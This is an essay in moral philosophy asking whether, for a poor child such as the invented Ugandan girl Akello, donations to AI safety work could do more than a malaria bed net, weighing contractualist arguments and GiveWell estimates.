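# Aid recipients as potential victims of AI catastrophe: what the overlap does to the choice between aid and AI safety

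## Two ways to help the same person

Akello is an invented child, but many real children are like her. She is two years old and lives in a village in northern Uganda where mosquitoes carry malaria. A donor could improve her chances of a long life in at least two ways. The donor could buy her an insecticide-treated bed net, which would make her less likely to die of malaria over the next couple of years. Or the donor could give the same money to people who are trying to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from killing most or all of humanity. If they make that outcome less likely, Akello becomes less likely to die in it, perhaps as a teenager or an adult.

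Near-term aid is help that begins to benefit very poor people within a few years, such as bed nets, vaccines and cash grants. Safety work is work meant to lower the chance that advanced AI kills most or all people. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills everyone or nearly everyone alive. Fraud, lost jobs and even a war fought with AI weapons don't count unless they kill that many people.

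Akello belongs both to the global poor, whom aid serves, and to the humanity whose future safety work aims to protect, though donors tend to treat the two causes as rivals with separate beneficiaries. An event that killed everyone would kill her and the other people aid could have helped. Few authors have directly asked whether this overlap makes safety work the better choice even for the people aid serves, or only changes how the two kinds of help compare.

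The question arises only for people already alive. Much of the philosophical case for preventing extinction rests on people who might live in later centuries, and they cannot use a bed net this year. It is also unclear what extinction would take from them, since they would never exist. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates the two groups for a related reason (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets). It points out that any particular possible person has only a minuscule chance of ever being born, whereas every living person gains some protection from death when the risk of extinction falls. A net hung today may also protect children born in the next year or two, but leaving them out keeps the comparison simple.

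### When the benefits of aid arrive

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. About 95 per cent of them died in the WHO's African region, where three-quarters of those who died were under five. Akello is in that age group.

A net hangs over the place where a child sleeps, and its insecticide kills or repels the mosquitoes that carry the parasite. According to *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, each net gives effective protection for around two years in most countries. For Uganda, GiveWell's staff put their central range at 1.5 to 2.3 years. Nets wear out and households lose them. The usual recommended interval between distribution campaigns is three years, so a child may spend part of each cycle under a net that gives little protection.

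Other malaria programmes also act quickly. WHO reports that 54 million children received seasonal malaria chemoprevention in 2024, preventive medicine given during the months when transmission is highest. The malaria vaccine RTS,S lowered the chance of dying by one-eighth among children who received it in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, according to a study in *The Lancet* cited in allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026).

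If a net saves Akello's life, it does so within about two years. She gains the years that follow, perhaps sixty of them. So the help is near-term in that its benefits begin soon, but most of them come decades later.

A net may also raise her income as an adult. GiveWell relies on two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria, which found long-term increases in income. The proposed explanation is that malaria in early childhood interferes with a sensitive period of development. GiveWell calls this evidence speculative and cuts the estimate by 70 per cent to allow for doubts about its quality. Even after that cut, higher income makes up roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the total benefit in its model of net distribution. Akello would see none of this money until she started work, some time in the 2040s, and most of it would come later.

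Cash helps people faster than the other common programmes. If a charity sent money to Akello's mother, the family could eat better within the week, and most of the extra consumption would come within months. Some families spend part of the money on a metal roof or a few goats, and that part pays off over several years.

### One risk that everyone shares

AI safety work takes place in AI companies, universities and government offices, not in Akello's village. Technical researchers look for training methods that make AI systems do what their developers intend, test new systems for dangerous behaviour, and build tools to monitor systems in use. Political work includes drafting laws or agreements that would hold back the riskiest kinds of development. Any given project may fail to lower the danger at all.

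If safety work succeeds, it lowers the risk of AI catastrophe for everyone at once, including Akello, her mother and a banker in Zurich. A donor could not buy this protection for Akello alone, and it would cost no more if the world had another billion people. Bed nets, by contrast, protect about two people each, so a second village needs more of them.

The two kinds of help also differ in how their effects are spread across a group. Suppose a million children each face a risk of dying, and a donor can lower each child's risk by half a percentage point. If the risk is malaria, and it strikes the children more or less independently, the donor can be nearly certain of saving about 5,000 of them. If the risk is an AI catastrophe, the donation has a 1 in 200 chance of saving all million children and otherwise saves none. Either way, the average number saved is 5,000, and each child's chance of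 survival rises by the same amount.

### Claims and the transmitter room

A benefit that reaches eight billion people can be enormous in total even if each person's share is tiny. So it matters a great deal whether a donor may add up the shares, and philosophers disagree about this.

The best-known case against adding up harms across people comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a passage reproduced in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, someone must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has up to an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon says we should rescue Jones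 now, however many people are watching.

A claim is a person's moral reason to want one option chosen, and its strength depends on how much she stands to gain from that option compared with the alternative. Jones has a strong claim to have the transmitter turned off, because that would spare him up to an hour of agony. Each viewer has a weak claim to have it left on, because she would otherwise miss a quarter of an hour of football. Pairwise comparison weighs one person's claim against one other person's at a time, without adding claims across people. Jones's claim is stronger than any single viewer's, so pairwise comparison favors turning the transmitter off however many people are watching.

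Scanlon's theory, contractualism, gives a reason for comparing people in this way. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong when it rests on principles that someone could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a person must object on her own behalf, and no one person bears a million small annoyances. No viewer loses more than fifteen minutes. On this view, treating the viewers' losses as one huge loss ignores the fact that they are separate people.

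Not everyone shares the intuition. Bertram doubted, half-jokingly, that football fans would agree with Scanlon. A reader who replied to Bertram objected more persuasively that Jones needs rescue from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. That difference, rather than Scanlon's ban on adding, might explain the intuition. The objection has less force for Akello's two options, since both protect people from death and they differ in the size of each person's chance of benefiting. The contractualist argument for aid depends on the further step of treating a small chance of escaping death like a small annoyance.

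Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says he was wrong to rule out all adding of claims across people. If the tide is rising around one stranger on one rock and five on another, he thinks a rescuer who can reach only one rock must go to the five. He now explains this by letting equal claims cancel one another until some are left over. He still thinks the technician clearly comes first, because claims add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and a stranger's passing enjoyment may not be something a rescuer has to consider while another person is in great pain. He admits that he has no general account of relevance and knows of no satisfactory account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

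### Prospects and outcomes

Jones's situation involves no uncertainty. Akello's involves little else, and there are two ways to judge an option for someone in her position.

Ex ante judgments are based on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will fall ill or whether a catastrophe will come, while ex post judgments are based on what happens to people in each possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Bob, who lives in a city full of cars, benefits from them every day, and dies when a blameless driver hits him. Ex ante, Bob had good reason to accept a rule that permits driving, because the benefits were large and the risk was very small. Ex post, the rule led to his death, and his complaint against it looks stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk if driving were banned. Scanlon favoured the ex post view in his 1998 book,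 but most contractualists, including Scanlon, have since moved to the ex ante view or a mixture of the two.

Rethink Priorities adopts an ex ante version, on which the strength of a person's claim depends at least partly on how much an act changes her expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Akello then has a claim to a net even though she would probably survive without one, and to safety work even though a catastrophe may never happen. On an ex post version, claims depend on actual results instead. Among the million children in the earlier example, a net programme saves several thousand who would otherwise have died, even if no one can identify them, while safety work either saves the whole million or makes no difference to any of them.

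A donor can compare two options without estimating any probabilities if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every possible outcome and better in some. For example, a net with working insecticide dominates an otherwise identical net without it at the same price. If no infected mosquito comes near Akello, the two nets are equally good, and if one does, the treated net is better.

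Partial dominance is weaker. It holds when one option is at least as good for everyone in some group, or in every outcome of some set, but not for all people or in all outcomes. People who live where there is no malaria get nothing from a net campaign in Uganda, so safety work is at least as good for each of them. The net is at least as good for Akello in every outcome where AI never threatens anyone, because there is then no AI threat for safety work to protect her from.

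### Six quantities

How much Akello gains from each option depends on six quantities.

- *m* is her chance of dying soon from a disease of poverty, in her case malaria, if no aid comes.
- *a* is the amount by which aid lowers that chance. With the net, her chance of dying of malaria is *m* minus *a*.
- *q* is the chance that an AI catastrophe kills her at a later date, supposing she is still alive by then.
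- *s* is the amount by which safety work lowers *q*.
- *T* is the number of years until the possible catastrophe.
- *L* is the number of years she would live after that date if the world avoids the catastrophe.

Both *a* and *s* are differences in percentage points. If a net halves a risk of 1 per cent, *a* is half a percentage point, not 50 per cent. If the dangerous date falls when Akello is twenty and she would otherwise live to seventy, *T* is 18 years and *L* is 50 years. Those ages are arbitrary, and a single date is a simplification, since a catastrophe could come in any year or never.

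The quantities *q*, *s* and *T* are the same for everyone alive when the danger comes, but the other three vary from person to person. A cousin of Akello's who lives in a part of Kampala with few mosquitoes has a smaller *m*, and a net can do less for her, so her *a* is smaller too. Akello's grandfather is seventy and may well die of something else before the eighteen years are up, in which case safety work would add nothing to his life.

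## The case for aid first

Suppose a donor gives AI researchers the money that would have bought nets for Akello's village. What could the donor say to Akello's mother? In a paper for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator begin with much the same question and expect that a good answer would be hard to find. They argue that if contractualism is true, and if donors have any duty to give, then other things being equal donors ought to fund work like net distribution before work against extinction. They do not try to prove that contractualism is true.

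### From Jones to the bed net

The first of the argument's three steps concerns harms that will certainly happen unless someone steps in. On this argument, contractualists should prevent a few grave harms of this kind before a far larger number of tiny ones, just as they would free Jones before sparing the viewers. Freeing Jones is if anything harder to justify than donating, because it takes something away from the viewers, while a donor who buys nets only leaves other people without a small benefit. If Jones should still come first, so should a person in grave need when helping her takes nothing from anyone.

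This does not rule out counting people. In the paper's example, a rescuer can either save Nora's life or keep some other people from becoming permanently paraplegic. If there is only one other person, the rescuer should save Nora. If there are two, the second could object that simply saving Nora treats him as if he weren't there, so the rescuer must acknowledge him somehow, such as by holding a lottery weighted in Nora's favour. Each further person strengthens the case for helping the group, until eventually the rescuer must do so. On the paper's view, papercuts never add up in this way, because each is too trivial to count beside a death. The paper doesn't specify exactly how bad a harm must be before it counts.

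The second step replaces harms with chances of harm. Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all 200. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, and helping Amy would save half a life. Judged ex ante, though, Amy stands to gain 50 times as much as any of the others, and Rethink Priorities concludes that her claim probably outweighs theirs. It allows for exceptions when the chances are close, so a contractualist can say that the rescuer should help 1,000 people who each face a 49 per cent risk before one person who faces 50 per cent.

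The analogy with Jones is strained here, because a 1 per cent chance of dying within the hour is not much like missing part of a football match. Most people would pay a great deal to escape that chance. The analogy improves as the smaller chance shrinks, so this step supports aid more firmly if safety work lowers each person's risk by one in a million than by one in a thousand.

The third step is the claim that aid charities lower some people's chance of dying by much more than safety charities lower anyone's. If so, the number of people who benefit from safety work, eight billion, cannot make up for how little each of them benefits. On this view, dying in an AI catastrophe is about as bad for the person who dies as a death that aid could have prevented. Extinction would be far worse overall, but no victim can raise that complaint on her own behalf.

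The paper acknowledges that this step is harder to defend for nets than for cash. Cash benefits whoever receives it, while a net saves only a child who would otherwise have died. A donor also rarely knows who will get the nets. Giving to a charity like AMF resembles picking people at random from a region, so the pool of possible recipients is very large and the gain to each may be fairly small. According to the paper, it is enough that everyone in the pool gains something.

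Aid may not do enough for any one child to justify putting it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donation buys bed nets for 1,000 of the 10 million children in a region, and each net lowers a child's chance of dying by half a percentage point. Before anyone knows where the nets will go, the donation lowers each child's chance of dying by five in ten million. A benefit that small is not obviously larger than what safety work does for the same child. The case for aid is much stronger if it is judged after the charity has chosen its villages, when a child who gets a net gains the full half a percentage point and children elsewhere gain nothing. A contractualist who puts aid first needs a reason to judge at that later point, and the paper doesn't give one.

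### What it would take for safety work to win

For people alive today, the third step depends on how large the risks are and how much a donor can reduce them. The paper itself raises this objection and calls it fair, since many people think AI is far more dangerous than asteroids.

For threats other than AI, they think the sizes of the risk reductions favour aid. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an extinction-causing asteroid strike at one in a million and the largest human-made threat other than AI at 1 in 30. They add the common assumption that work against extinction might lower the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, but it is unclear whether they mean a ten-thousandth of the existing risk or 0.01 percentage points. If the work removes a ten-thousandth of a 1-in-30 threat, each person's chance of dying falls by one in 300,000, and a bed net that lowers a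 child's risk by half a percentage point does 1,500 times as much for her. If the work removes 0.01 percentage points, the net does 50 times as much.

Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety work "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the chance of extinction is high enough and the donor can make a large enough difference. But the catastrophe would have to come soon enough to kill people who are now alive. Even then, cutting the risk by one basis point would give each person only a small fraction of the benefit of escaping death. People also disagree enormously about the chance that AI causes extinction in the next several decades, and many estimates are quite low. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people hold views on which safety work would come out ahead of poverty work.

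For people alive today, contractualism favours aid only if *a* is much larger than *s*. This is a much weaker conclusion than the title *If contractualism, then AMF* suggests, and the paper gives a rough figure for *s* but none for *a*. The size of the budget also matters, since enough money for safety work might reduce each person's risk by more than a bed net reduces a child's.

### Ten patients and 100 million citizens

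The case for helping the few is stronger when the gap between their claims and those of the many is wider. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who could either pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it. The research would benefit a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes. Arthur's money would halve that risk. On average the research would save 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

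Curran argues against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. She uses Arthur's choice to model the choice between helping people now and helping those future people.

Ex ante, treatment would raise each patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the alternative would raise each citizen's by 0.00005 of a percentage point. A patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong, so pairwise comparison requires Arthur to treat the ten.

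Some philosophers reject strict pairwise comparison and let weaker claims add up when they are relevant to the stronger competing claim. Saving ten people from quadriplegia might then outweigh saving one from death. If a tiny risk of death were relevant to near-certain death, enough citizens' claims could together outweigh the patient's. Curran finds this implausible. Nobody would experience the citizens' small losses as one large loss, just as nobody would experience the viewers' lost minutes of football that way. It also seems disrespectful to a dying patient to weigh such slight risks against her life.

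She supports this with a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A lesser harm is relevant to a greater one only if a person may refuse to suffer the lesser harm to spare someone else the greater. You may refuse to die for a stranger, but you may not let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility, and nobody else is there to help. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, and Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross anyway. Tiny risks of death therefore fail the test when someone else faces a large one. She notes that some people respond differently to a more abstract version, in which saving the child means entering a low-risk death lottery, but she trusts judgments about everyday situations more.

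Harry's road is a fair comparison for Arthur's citizens but a poor one for the 200 people whose claims compete with Amy's. Many people would admire a bystander who accepted a 1 per cent chance of being killed to remove a stranger's 50 per cent chance of dying, without thinking the bystander had a duty to do so. If the bystander may refuse, the test does not exclude the claims of the 200, and a theory that allows some adding of claims could imply that the rescuer should help them. Claims stop counting somewhere between one chance in a hundred and one in two million, and where they stop could decide whether claims to safety work count at all.

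Curran argues that the ex post view also favors helping the patients. In no outcome does Arthur's research save 50 people, because without it either nobody would have died or all 100 million citizens would have. The research barely changes the likelihood of those deaths, so each citizen's complaint against dying shrinks almost to nothing. The patients' claims prevail even on views that allow some adding of different people's complaints, because Arthur cannot reasonably expect the research to save anyone.

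Curran argues that even if the real AI risk is much higher than in Arthur's case, the citizens' claims would be little stronger, because their weakness comes mainly from how little the donation lowers the risk. If the citizens faced a 20 per cent chance of dying and Arthur could lower it to 19.99995 per cent, each would gain exactly as much as before. In Akello's case, a high *q* does little to strengthen her claim to safety work unless *s* is also high, though a low *q* does limit the claim, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

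Curran allows that a high starting risk might matter in one way, because people who face it can expect to fare badly and some theories give extra weight to helping the badly off. Akello is already badly off, so such a theory would make her claim to either option stronger than a richer person's.

Curran attributes the small reductions to our having little power to control the very far future. That explanation does not automatically apply to a catastrophe that might come when Akello is twenty. Donors may have little power over that catastrophe too, but not because it is far away in time.

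### The volcano above the city

This reasoning may also rule out things that governments rightly do. Curran raises this worry herself in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, using the example of a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in the city below. The government can pay either for an engineering project that would make the city safe, saving 5,000 lives on average, or for a treatment that would save one patient, Donald. Contractualism seems to imply that the government should treat Donald, which Curran admits is hard to accept.

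Her main reply is to judge whole programmes rather than single projects. A country that guards against many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save lives eventually, even if it cannot expect any one project to do so. She offers this defence only to contractualists who judge ex post, and it works best when success is nearly certain. Helping Donald would still take priority over a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, unless the theory allowed some adding up of different people's claims. Curran doubts that the defence could cover work on catastrophic risks, because donors would need to fund an impractical number of tiny risk reductions before they could expect to save anyone. For a contractualist who judges ex ante, as Rethink Priorities does, the project still improves each resident's chances by only 0.05 percentage points, so helping Donald still takes priority.

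The same objection applies to bed nets. In another of Curran's cases, a cheap pill would protect 100 million people who each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease. She remarks that, ex ante, this looks much like ordinary public health policy, yet contractualism implies that we should instead fund an expensive treatment for one dying man. A net campaign is similar. If a net lowers Akello's risk by half a percentage point, one of Arthur's patients gains about 200 times as much from treatment, so strict pairwise comparison favours the patient however many nets the money could buy. Rethink Priorities does say its argument leaves open whether other options would beat aid.

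A contractualist could avoid this by letting the children's claims add up against the patient's. But then she needs a cut-off that admits the half a percentage point each child gets from a net and excludes *s*, the benefit each person gets from safety work. That looks easy if *s* is one in a million, but if it is one in a thousand, the net's benefit is only five times larger, and a cut-off between the two would be hard to defend.

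### Who belongs to which group

The case for aid also has support outside contractualism. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno 2022) starts from the idea that an outcome can only be better or worse for someone. Moreno concludes that we should help the person with the strongest claim, after discounting each claim by the chance that our help will succeed. On this view, saving one person from paraplegia with certainty should come before lowering another person's chance of death by one in 100,000. Moreno leaves room for work to prevent extinction if its chance of success is high enough.

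She also compares malaria nets with AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Misaligned AI may never affect anyone alive today, she writes, and it certainly won't affect the people who will die of malaria within the next year because they lack a net. That is true, but nobody can identify those people in advance. Akello might be one of them. More probably she will survive the year without a net and face whatever risk AI poses later. Since nobody knows which will happen, she has a stake in both kinds of help.

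Curran describes the 100 million citizens as "a vast number of other people", so none of the ten patients is among them. Keeping the groups separate suits her purpose, because the citizens stand in for people in the far future, whom no medical treatment today could save. Her verdict would be the same even if the patients were among the citizens. An untreated patient would almost certainly die before the AI research could help her, so she would want the treatment.

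Rethink Priorities implicitly places the same people on both sides of the comparison. Amy is not one of the 200, but the living people who gain from work to prevent extinction include the children who would sleep under the nets. Yet Rethink Priorities compares the gains from aid and safety work as if they went to different people, and never asks which option would be better for a child who gains from both.

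Their ex ante measure of a claim compares Akello's prospects with the net to her prospects without it. If the donor's only alternative to the net is safety work, her prospects without the net include the gain from that work, which must be subtracted from her claim to the net. If her gain from the net (*a*) is 50 times her gain from safety work (*s*), the subtraction barely weakens her claim. If the two are nearly equal, she may have little reason to prefer either.

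## The case that safety work serves aid recipients too

Suppose a bed net saves Akello's life when she is three, and an AI catastrophe kills her when she is seven. The net gives her four more years, which matter a great deal to her and her mother but are a small part of the sixty-odd years the donor hoped to give her. If such a catastrophe is likely to happen soon, aid gives most of the children it saves only a few more years. Safety work, if it succeeds, lets them live the rest of their lives, and it protects Akello as fully as it protects anyone in a rich country. So she may have more reason to want the donor to fund AI safety research than to fund her net.

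Michael St. Jules made a version of this argument in a comment on the Rethink Priorities paper. He applies the paper's standard, the largest improvement in any one person's prospects, to someone who gets a bednet. Where AMF works, malaria typically kills fewer than 0.3 per cent of people a year, and a net lasts about two years. Even a net that removed the whole risk would therefore lower a person's chance of dying by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Enough money for safety work might lower everyone's risk by more than that. If so, he writes, safety work "might even be better for those who would otherwise receive bednets".

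GiveWell's estimates give almost the same figure. It puts the yearly death rate from malaria and associated causes among Ugandan children without nets at 0.64 per cent, about twice St. Jules's rate. One reason is that GiveWell assumes malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths for each death that the usual statistics attribute to it. But it also estimates that a net prevents only 51 per cent of these deaths, so over two years a net lowers a child's risk of death by 0.65 percentage points. Combining GiveWell's lowest estimates for different places gives about a quarter of a point, and combining its highest gives about one point.

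Some children may gain more than 0.6 points. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* describes a rural sample from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), in an area where malaria spreads intensely. Children born in the year after a net campaign had mortality 1.3 points lower than other children, though the interval is wide, from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3.

St. Jules raises a case that is harder for his argument to handle. Some people with weak immune systems are much more likely to die if they catch malaria, and doctors can identify some of them in advance. Parts of the region where AMF works have around 300 cases per 1,000 people a year. If malaria killed half of the immunocompromised people who caught it, full protection would lower such a person's annual risk of death by 15 percentage points. He guesses that only a minority of people who work on extinction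 risks think they could match that reduction, even with the entire endowment of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

He calls the 15-point estimate naive, partly because one person may account for several of the 300 cases. Studies suggest that many children in high-burden areas have five or more infections a year (Ritchie, 2026, *A never-ending childhood of malaria*). Suppose, as an extreme case, that only 60 people in every 1,000 catch malaria but each of them catches it five times. An immunocompromised child then has a 6 per cent chance of being one of the 60. A net that stopped half of her infections would still leave two or three, each with an even chance of killing her. On these assumptions, the net lowers her overall risk of death by about one point rather than 15.

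Fischer replied that St. Jules was right to focus on these probabilities, because the answer depends on them. He is pessimistic about anyone's ability to reduce AI risk, so he expects AMF to be the better choice. He added that safety work might sometimes make a catastrophe more likely, and that even mild risk aversion would then strengthen the case for AMF.

His pessimism is about *s*, and he could still think that *q* is very high. St. Jules observes that people who put the danger from AI above 85 per cent tend to doubt that we can lower it much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates as far apart as 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. Some people who give such estimates mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to AI, which need not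 kill Akello. Someone at either extreme could favour the net, because they think the risk is either very small already or very hard to reduce. Safety work does most for Akello if the danger is large and mostly avoidable.

Fischer's point about risk aversion is weaker when the question is what would be best for Akello. Suppose a safety programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering her risk of dying by two percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by one. A donor who is averse to risking harm might well avoid it. But the programme lowers Akello's overall chance of dying by 0.8 points, slightly more than the net does. If she wants to stay alive, she has no obvious reason to care that the reduction comes from a gamble over probabilities. She might have a different reason for caution, which is that dying at three is worse than dying at twenty.

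### One donation or a large budget

St. Jules doesn't argue that safety work is the better choice for an ordinary donor. He supposes that $100,000 spent on malaria programmes could nearly eliminate a 1 per cent risk of death for some especially vulnerable person. The same sum would pay for at most about two people to work on catastrophic risks for a year, and he finds it hard to see how they could lower anyone's risk by a percentage point. The same is true of each additional $100,000. Yet he thinks many people who worry about AI would expect $100 million, about what Open Philanthropy was then granting through GiveWell each year, to lower the risk by more than a percentage point.

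Whether aid or safety work does more for an aid recipient can depend on the size of the budget, because extra aid mostly reaches extra people. GiveWell's largest grant, $276 million for bed nets in the DRC, will buy about 90 million nets, according to Coefficient Giving. A child there still sleeps under one net, and is about as safe as if a much smaller grant had paid for it. But extra money for safety work lowers the same risk a little further for all eight billion people, at least until the good projects run out.

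Suppose, for example, that 10,000 donors have $100,000 each, and that every $100,000 of safety work lowers everyone's risk of dying by one in a million (an invented figure). On GiveWell's estimates for Uganda, one donor could provide nets for about 4,500 young children. This would lower each child's risk by 0.65 percentage points, 6,500 times as much as if the donor funded safety work. Under pairwise comparison, every donor should therefore buy nets.

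Together, though, the donors have a billion dollars. If they all buy nets, they protect 45 million young children, each of whom still gains only 0.65 points. If they all fund safety work, they lower the risk by a full point for everyone, including those children. So when every donor does what pairwise comparison requires, each child who gets a net can end up less protected from death than if the money had funded safety work.

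The size of the budget doesn't change the verdict here for a donor who adds up expected lives. On the same assumptions, $100,000 saves about 30 young children if spent on nets and an expected 8,000 people if spent on safety work. A budget 10,000 times larger multiplies both numbers by 10,000, so safety work still saves more. Budget size can reverse the verdict only for a donor who compares people one at a time, and she then has to decide what counts as one act.

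An individual donor can reasonably say that she controls only her own money. If others will buy nets whatever she does, her $100,000 of safety work gives Akello one extra chance in a million, which is a poor substitute for a net. A foundation or government deciding how to spend hundreds of millions can't make that argument. It is also unclear whether contractualists should accept it from the individual donor. Scanlon's test concerns which principles people could reasonably reject, and a principle is something many people can follow. Rethink Priorities sets principles aside to keep its discussion simple and considers claims on a single donor. If the question is instead which principle donors in general should follow, the billion-dollar comparison seems more relevant than the $100,000 one.

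Another reader of the paper, Eli, asked how a society of contractualists could coordinate on problems like climate change, where each person's contribution makes little difference. Fischer answered that it depends on the alternatives, and that we plausibly don't owe it to anyone to address climate change ahead of more pressing needs, such as those of starving children. Eli objected that if everyone thought this way, the scientists would all leave to earn money for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), and nobody would be left to work on the climate. Someone else pointed out that everyone who needed a malaria net would have one long before all the scientists had left. AMF's *Closing the malaria gap* says the charity could use another $4 to 5 billion over six years. That is a lot of money, but donors could run out of villages that need nets. The case for aid would then depend on how much the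 next-best programme does for each person it reaches.

Extra aid money can also help children who already have some protection, by replacing worn nets sooner or adding vaccines and preventive medicine. But the benefit is limited by the risk each child faces. At GiveWell's rate for Uganda, a child without a net has roughly a 1.9 per cent chance of dying of malaria between her second and fifth birthdays. The possible benefit is larger in the DRC, where about one child in 12 dies before the age of five and GiveWell attributes more than half of those deaths to malaria. Complete protection from malaria from birth would reduce a child's risk of dying before five there by more than four percentage points.

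The benefit of safety work is also limited, so more money strengthens the case for it only if *q* is large enough to allow a large *s*.

### Six ways Akello's life could go

If safety work dominated aid for Akello, a donor could choose it without estimating any of these probabilities. To check whether it does, we can divide the possibilities in two ways. A catastrophe may happen whatever the donor does, only if the donor doesn't fund safety work, or not at all. In each case, malaria either would or would not kill Akello if she had no net.

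The table below shows the age at which she would die in each outcome. This assumes that malaria would kill her at three, any catastrophe would come when she is twenty, she would otherwise live to seventy, and the net would save her if she needs it. The ages are invented.

| AI catastrophe | Without a net, malaria would... | Age at death with aid | Age at death with safety work | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
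| Comes whatever the donor does | kill her | 20 | 3 | Aid |
| Comes whatever the donor does | spare her | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| Comes only without safety work | kill her | 20 | 3 | Aid |
| Comes only without safety work | spare her | 20 | 70 | Safety work |
| Never comes | kill her | 70 | 3 | Aid |
| Never comes | spare her | 70 | 70 | Equal |

If malaria would kill Akello, aid is better for her in every case, even if a catastrophe is unavoidable, because the net still gives her 17 years. Safety work gives her nothing, because she would die long before the danger it was meant to prevent. If malaria would spare her, safety work gives her an extra 50 years in one case and makes no difference in the other two. Akello is now two, and nobody knows whether malaria would kill her, so neither option dominates across all the possibilities.

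GiveWell's 51 per cent figure means that nearly half of the children whom malaria would kill without a net would die of it even with one. Neither aid nor safety work helps those children, so the two are equally good for them.

The table also leaves out the harm malaria does to children who survive it, and that omission favours safety work. Ritchie describes an ordinary infection as days of fever, shaking chills, vomiting and pounding headaches. A net would spare Akello some of this even if malaria was never going to kill her, and it might raise her income later. Once these benefits count, aid is better in both of the rows marked "equal", so safety work no longer dominates even for children whom malaria would not kill. Safety work is better for these children only if it prevents a catastrophe, though its advantage in that case is enormous.

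Some safety work could leave people worse off than if the donor had done nothing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying advanced AI gives researchers time to make it safer, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime, and some of them might have lived if AI had brought new medical treatments sooner. St. Jules makes the same point about campaigns to pause AI development. A delay could take away the only chance Akello's seventy-year-old grandfather has of such a treatment, but he would keep that chance if the donor paid for safety research that doesn't slow AI down.

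### Before anyone knows which child she is

Safety work can be the better prospect for Akello even though it would do nothing for her if malaria killed her first. Similarly, a smoke alarm can be a sensible purchase even if the buyer later dies in a car crash.

Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe when she is twenty, and a large safety budget would lower that to 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the malaria figures come from GiveWell's estimates for Uganda. If we ignore every other cause of death before seventy, and any malaria after the net wears out, she has an 89.4 per cent chance of reaching seventy with the net and a 90.8 per cent chance with the safety work. If she could understand the choice and wanted above all to live to old age, she should ask for the safety work. If the same budget lowered her risk of dying in a catastrophe by only half a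 percentage point, the net would give her a slightly better chance of reaching seventy.

If Akello's mother asked why the money for nets went to AI researchers, the donor might be able to answer honestly that it gave her daughter a better chance of a long life than a net would have. This is a stronger answer than appealing to the eight billion other people who benefit, because it doesn't require Akello to give anything up for them. But it's only true if the donor's budget is large enough to make *s* bigger than *a*, or nearly so, which $100,000 probably isn't.

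The answer would also be hard to give Akello's mother if Akello died of malaria the next year. She could say that, as things turned out, a net might have saved her daughter and the safety work did nothing for her. Many parents would be in that position. A commenter on *AI can solve all EA problems so why keep focusing on them*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many children will die of malaria in the next five years even if advanced AI then eradicates every disease. At the 2024 rate, malaria would kill about three million people in that time, most of them young children. Each of those children might have good reason ex ante to prefer safety work, even though it would come too late to help them.

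Even ex ante, safety work can't improve Akello's chances at every age. In the example above, she has a 99.4 per cent chance of reaching her tenth birthday with the net and a 98.7 per cent chance without it. Safety work can't close that gap, because the catastrophe it might prevent would come ten years after that birthday. It can only make her more likely to reach seventy. How much that should count against a greater chance of dying at three depends on how many years of life each option protects, and therefore on when the catastrophe would come.

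## How timing makes each benefit depend on the other

On one view, the chance that a child saved from malaria will later be a victim of an AI catastrophe reduces the benefit of saving her, by an amount a donor can estimate. The donor still has to compare the remaining benefit with what safety work would do for the same child. This view falls between two others. A donor who expects a catastrophe within ten years might conclude that bed nets are hardly worth buying, while another might ignore the forecast because a child with malaria needs help whatever happens later.

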